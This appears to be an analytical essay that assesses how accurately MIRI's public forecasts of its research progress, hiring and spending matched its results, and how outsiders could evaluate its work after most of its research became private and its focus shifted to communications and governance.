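MIRI's predictions look more accurate under Garrabrant's new headings. "Embedded world-models" replaces logical uncertainty and naturalized induction. "Robust delegation", which is about building capable agents that people can trust with a task, covers most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification. Decision theory keeps its name. MIRI converted the old scores to the new headings, which leaves nine predictions for 2015-2017 instead of 15 and lowers the average miss from 14/15 (about 0.93) to 6/9 (about 0.67).

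Merging three research areas into robust delegation made the predictions look more accurate, although the forecasting had not improved. In each year, the score for robust delegation equals the highest of the three scores it replaced, which fits the rule that a rating follows the most important result. For 2016, Soares had predicted 1, 3 and 3 in the old areas, and the ratings were 4, 1 and 2, so he was off by six steps in total. Under the new heading, the prediction is 3 and the rating is 4, a miss of one step. The 2015 shortfall in error tolerance no longer appears.

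MIRI itself told readers that the 2016 predictions now looked more accurate than they had been. It also printed the scores for the old areas, and without them the effect would have been hard to measure.

Eight months later, Bourgon used only the new headings in the review of 2017 and did not repeat the warning, though a footnote directed readers to the March post. He also gave the 2016 prediction for embedded world-models as 3, where the earlier posts have 5 or "sizable". This error is probably a slip, because it raises the average miss to 8/9 and so makes MIRI look worse, but it would have misled anyone who read only that review.

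### The last research forecasts

Garrabrant's predictions covered February to December 2018 and included two new categories. One was subsystem alignment, which means making sure the parts of an AI system don't work against one another.

| Area | Predicted for 2018 | Rated |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | 2 | 2 |
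| Other | 2 | 2 |

The forecasts for 2018 missed by 0.8 on average, the same as for 2017, but this time the wrong ones were all too high rather than too low. MIRI explained that it had kept more of its research private than Garrabrant had expected. The scale did not count private research, so a low score could mean that MIRI had made little progress or only that it had disclosed little. Bourgon described the published results as "interesting (though not groundbreaking)" and asked readers not to treat the ratings as MIRI's view of its overall progress.

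Garrabrant does not seem to have graded generously. Embedded world-models would have scored a 2 if he had included the "untrollable prior", Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian solution to one of the problems behind logical induction. He counted it for 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, although MIRI wrote it up in 2018. "Embedded Agency", which MIRI expected to be among its most useful publications of 2018, is in the "other" category, with a rating of 2. The scale was designed to measure technical results, so a good explanation of old problems doesn't raise a rating much.

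MIRI registered no predictions for 2019, saying it couldn't tell what it would disclose. That is a fair reason not to forecast published research, but MIRI could still have predicted its progress on all its research, including private work, and published the grades without the results. Outsiders would have had to trust those grades, as they had since 2015.

### Hiring and spending

Forecasts of staff and money are easier to check, because nobody has to decide what "modest" means.

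| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| July 2015: a core research team of about ten | Seven in March 2017 |
| December 2017: around ten new research staff by the end of 2019 | Eight, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
| April 2017: spending of about $2.25 million in 2017 | Just under $2.1 million |
| December 2017: spending of about $2.8 million in 2018 | Just over $3.75 million |
| Late 2018: spending of $4.4-5.5 million in 2019 | About $6 million |

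MIRI (2015) told donors that $500,000 would pay for the planned team of ten researchers. In *Targets 1 and 2*, MIRI described this as about as large as it could grow in the near term. The fundraiser brought in $632,011. MIRI doubled its team from three to six during 2015, then slowed hiring to train the newcomers. In October 2016, when the team was still well short of ten, Bourgon described a medium-term plan for 13 to 17 researchers. In March 2017 he expected to reach ten within three or four months. His review of 2017 names five new research staff but gives no total, and Taylor's group was moving on, so the review doesn't show whether MIRI met that deadline.

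MIRI came closer with its second hiring plan. In May 2019, Bourgon reported three new researchers and lowered his forecast to between six and eight, with some hope of nine or ten. In December, MIRI (2019) reported eight, which was within his revised range. He had published the revision early enough for donors to take it into account.

Bourgon judged his spending projections for 2017 "fairly accurate". That is reasonable, though the total fell just below his revised range. In 2018 MIRI spent about a third more than he had projected, mostly because donors gave far more than expected and he found uses for the money. He listed about $170,000 for internships and $300,000 for securing and fitting out a new office, along with more recruiting workshops and higher salaries for some staff. Near the end of the year he raised his estimate to $3.5 million, which was still about $250,000 too low.

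In 2019, MIRI again spent more than it had forecast. Bourgon wrote that the total was in line with the higher end of estimates MIRI had revised internally early in the year, but it was above the range he had given donors. In the same December post, Soares reported that that year's research progress had been "slower than expected". Readers could check spending against the earlier forecast, but they had nothing to compare Soares's remark with, because MIRI had stopped publishing predictions seven months before.

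## What could outsiders learn once most of the research was private?

Before most of MIRI's research became private, outsiders examined it closely once. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was deciding whether to fund a large expansion of MIRI, and it asked other researchers to read MIRI's papers. The papers came from roughly the period that MIRI graded in its reviews of 2015 and 2016, so the researchers' verdict is the best available check on those grades.

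### The assessment of 2016

MIRI picked five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how a system can reason reliably about computations similar to its own. These weren't necessarily MIRI's five strongest pieces, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what further hires would be likely to add and had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff.

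Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up the four written papers so that two advisers read each one. Steinhardt had already told MIRI that he thought decision theory was unlikely to be relevant. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. MIRI hadn't written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential for the time being. It presented the result to Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, and only they assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

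The advisers mostly doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy had a low opinion of the agenda's relevance but called that opinion tentative. It noted that Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

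Reviewers also found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers' discussion suggested that MIRI's total output was about what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. Despite its "strong reservations", Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000, instead of the $1.5 million a year that would have let MIRI grow as fast as it could. It gave several reasons that had little to do with the papers, including MIRI's early writing on how to give machines the right values and the time its staff had spent on the review.

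MIRI rated its progress on logical uncertainty as 5, or "sizable", for both years. Part of the gap arises because MIRI asked how far the year's best result had advanced a problem it already considered important, while the reviewers also asked whether the problem mattered. The 2016 grade rested on logical induction, which none of the outside academics had seen. The 2015 grade is harder to reconcile with the reviews. The best-reviewed paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about reflective reasoning, where MIRI had given itself only a 3. Its outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. That was one person's opinion, but the reviewers' ranking was nearly the reverse of MIRI's.

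MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy published the prediction along with MIRI's later comments. MIRI was right about the reaction, and it deserves credit for recording its expectation beforehand. But if it was also right about the reason, even skilled outsiders could learn little about its progress from its papers.

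Someone who donated to MIRI that winter objected to the comparison with a graduate student. The donor knew Oxford's doctoral students in mathematics and thought the work might match that of the most talented ones. The donor also argued that laying the foundations of a new field is slower than filling in the details of an old one, and that a well-framed problem may turn out to have an easy solution. A review that rewards difficult proofs would undervalue this kind of work.

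One of the reviewers replied with extracts from the reviews, including a complaint that a paper about assigning probabilities with limited computing power did not discuss how much computing its method would need. The donor accepted that the reviewers had considered whether the theory suited its purpose, and identified a narrower disagreement about why MIRI had not clearly explained the value of some of its work. The donor was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, whereas Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much to explain.

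Open Philanthropy increased its support after MIRI published "Logical Induction", granting $3.75 million in 2017, largely because an expert reviewer thought highly of the paper. Dewey, writing separately, put the chance that this line of research would be very helpful at around 10%. Outsiders could read several of the lukewarm reviews from 2016, but when a reader later asked how the foundation had reached its 2017 decision, it replied that it didn't have permission to share the expert reviewer's name or reasoning.

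### Why MIRI stopped publishing

MIRI began its new research directions in 2017 and explained its publication policy in its late 2018 strategy update. Under the policy, which it called nondisclosed by default, "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless somebody decides to release them, usually because publication would have a specific benefit for safety.

The update gave several reasons for keeping research private. A better understanding of how reasoning works might help people build more powerful AI before anybody knows how to control it. Researchers could think more freely if they didn't have to decide whether an idea carried this risk before telling a colleague about it. MIRI was also in a hurry, and preferred doing research to explaining half-finished thoughts to a wide audience. Soares had already complained that writing took up too much of 2016.

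The danger of helping others build powerful AI is a good reason to withhold particular results. The other reasons are about convenience and speed, and would also apply to harmless work. Together they justify a very broad policy, under which outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI has made a dangerous discovery, an unfinished one, or none.

MIRI continued to publish some research. Its account of 2020 highlighted Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a theory of agency in which the boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends on how one divides up the situation. It also highlighted infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with reasoners that may not have the truth among the possibilities they consider. Mathematicians could evaluate both, but MIRI (2020) warned that its public work was "unrepresentative" of the whole, so outsiders could not judge the private research by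 these theories.

### From steady progress to failure

Outsiders were left with MIRI's own descriptions of its work. In May 2019 Bourgon wrote that progress on the new directions during 2018 had been "steady and significant" and in line with MIRI's high expectations. In the same sentence, Bourgon conceded that the work was going significantly slower than MIRI would like, partly because of the usual difficulties of writing software.

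Soares was more downbeat in December. He had a sense of "steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For instance, he might notice that order theory (the mathematics of rankings) was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He was disappointed that he had spent so much time clearing up his own confusion, and said he had expected exciting results sooner. He still expected them "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to hire around ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

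A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". It had aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains modern neural networks. Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to make it their main work. Soares could not tell whether it had failed because of "implementation failures on our part", "the inherent difficulty of the domain" or "flaws in the underlying theory". MIRI reported that some of the staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the research and others had moved to different experiments.

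A donor would have wanted to know whether MIRI had carried out a good plan badly, which might also affect its next project, or whether the problem was simply very hard, in which case the bet may have been reasonable. Soares was candid about his uncertainty, but the post gives no example of what the researchers had built or tried, so outsiders couldn't judge for themselves.

The earlier statements arguably misled people. Bourgon wrote in May 2019 that progress had met high expectations but was well below what MIRI wanted, which could be true of almost any year. Soares made his December forecast in an appeal for $1 million, and he gave no specific result or date that readers could hold him to. Looking back in 2020, MIRI recalled that it had reported steady progress and disappointing concrete results, but did not mention that it had also told donors to expect exciting results soon.

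The case that MIRI's leaders really changed their minds is stronger. Soares disclosed his disappointment in the fundraising post, where he had the most reason to hide it. MIRI also planned to keep hiring at the same rate, which would have been strange if its leaders had already given up on the research. When they did lose hope, they announced it within a year and held no fundraiser that winter, saying they would wait until they had firmer plans to present to donors. In 2019 Soares reported feeling that he understood more. The word "progress" made this sound like better evidence than it was, but he could have had the feeling honestly while the project was heading for failure.

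### What readers did with the reports

An independent reviewer of AI safety charities tried to compare each organisation's research with its budget every year, in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reviewer had long been impressed by MIRI, but found at the end of 2018 that MIRI had published almost nothing that year, and didn't know what to do about it. The reviewer thought that refusing to fund secret research would push people to publish dangerous ideas for money. But funding it on trust would invite abuse, since a group might be silent because it had failed, or because it enjoyed believing that it had exciting secrets. Large donors could read the private work and vouch for it, but the reviewer knew of no such arrangement at MIRI.

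The reviewer could still compare organisations' finances. At the end of 2019, MIRI had $9.35 million in cash and pledges, or about 1.4 years of its planned spending. The reviewer gave little weight to Soares's admission of slow progress, reasoning that differences between organisations' reports mostly reflected how optimistic the organisations were or how keen they were to sell themselves.

A commenter on LessWrong disagreed, and thought a somewhat negative report didn't look like an attempt to deceive, whereas a report that all was well would have been more worrying. The commenter had often relied heavily on MIRI's annual self-reports and its few explicit results to judge how the research was going. Without them, the commenter feared finding out only after five years that MIRI had long been losing faith in the work. The bad news came after one year, and Soares's disappointment had given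 some warning of it.

Another participant doubted that outsiders had lost much through secrecy. Hardly anyone in universities or industry had checked MIRI's work when it was open, and the few who engaged with it mostly said they didn't see why it would succeed. This is a fair point about everyday scrutiny, but Open Philanthropy had been able to carry out its review because it had papers to send to reviewers.

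Donors gave generously without such detailed evidence. MIRI's income rose from $2.29 million in 2016 to $5.85 million in 2017, then fell to just over $5.1 million in 2018. According to MIRI, cryptocurrency made up 42% of contributions in 2017, when the market peaked in December, and 23% in 2018. The rest of its income grew from about $3.4 million to about $3.9 million between those years. These figures don't show that the reviews brought in money. The only review published in 2017 came out in March, long before the cryptocurrency peak.

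By December 2020 MIRI had received about $6.4 million for the year. Open Philanthropy gave $4.38 million, another grantmaker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $903,000, and everyone else gave about $1.1 million. In 2013 individuals had provided nearly all of MIRI's income. A large funder could question MIRI in private, so it needed a public review less than the donors who read Muehlhauser's posts did.

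### Reports on a different kind of work

MIRI scaled back its alignment research from late 2020 and turned towards communications and governance in 2023. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) states the new objective, which is to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide. Outsiders can see whether that has happened, but governments might refuse however well MIRI made its case, so judging its work would require intermediate goals.

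The first recap was mostly about attention. MIRI wrote in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since 2022, that Yudkowsky's article in TIME and his TED talk "appear to have had a big impact". The article had been the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and had prompted a question at a White House briefing. These facts are better evidence of impact than a count of visitors to MIRI's own site, but they don't show whether anyone with power had changed their mind.

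In its year-end update for 2024, MIRI (2024) concluded that alignment research, its own and others', had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. The update described a year of hiring and training, with governance papers, an introduction to AI risk and a book on the way. One reader, who had expected a list of the year's output, followed the links to two governance papers and four media appearances by Yudkowsky, and asked if that was everything. A member of the communications team replied that it wasn't, but that the year's public output had been "quite small" and the website presented it badly.

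The update did contain plans that readers could check a year later. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out in September 2025. MIRI released a large online supplement to it, and its governance team produced papers and a draft international agreement. MIRI had forecast spending of $6.5 million to $7 million for 2025 and expected to end the year at about $7.1 million. MIRI's fundraising post (2025) contains the results but doesn't compare them with the forecasts.

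Before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published, MIRI called the book its major attempt to warn policymakers and the public in a newsletter. In December 2025 it said it was too early to assess the book's impact confidently, but it saw "promising signs". The book had reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and interviews with its authors had received millions of views. Staff found their conversations with policymakers more productive than a year earlier, and members of Congress had told them that the book influenced their thinking. MIRI acknowledged that media coverage was not the goal, that reviews had been polarised, and that the costs far exceeded the income, as the authors had expected.

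This is a restrained verdict, but it relies heavily on what people told MIRI privately, and the post mentions no earlier target for the book's influence. MIRI wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and kinds of communication worked. In his first review, 12 years earlier, Muehlhauser had regretted the lack of such measurement.

A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for a list of outputs and budgets for recent years. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that there was no such list mainly because MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, rather than because it feared speeding up AI. He added that donors who preferred to buy a known product should give MIRI less. When pressed for examples, he said, speaking only for himself, that the agent foundations research and the book were each a "slam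 dunk", and that a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing".

Sabien also thought that MIRI was "pretty calibrated" when it estimated a project's chances. Outsiders have no recent forecasts to check this against, and the old ones offer little support. Open Philanthropy's reviewers would hardly have called the research a slam dunk, as Sabien did, though he was thinking partly of its later influence on how people discuss agency.

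MIRI still compares its results with its goals when it reports on fundraising. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. It states the shortfall plainly and also calls the total the strongest fundraising outcome in MIRI's history. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million.

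MIRI reports on its other work less strictly. *Announcing* (2026), its June newsletter, lists an article in The Hill, television appearances, six governance papers and AI StopWatch, a new service that publishes news and commentary every day. In December, MIRI had expected to respond more to the news and to produce less new material. The list fits the first expectation better than the second, and the newsletter does not discuss the difference. It also mentions a survey of people's views on extinction risk before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. MIRI had been missing this kind of measurement, but the newsletter gives no figures. In autumn 2026, the six newest posts on MIRI's blog included a collection of Chinese statements on AI governance and a giveaway of 1,000 e-books, but no annual review.
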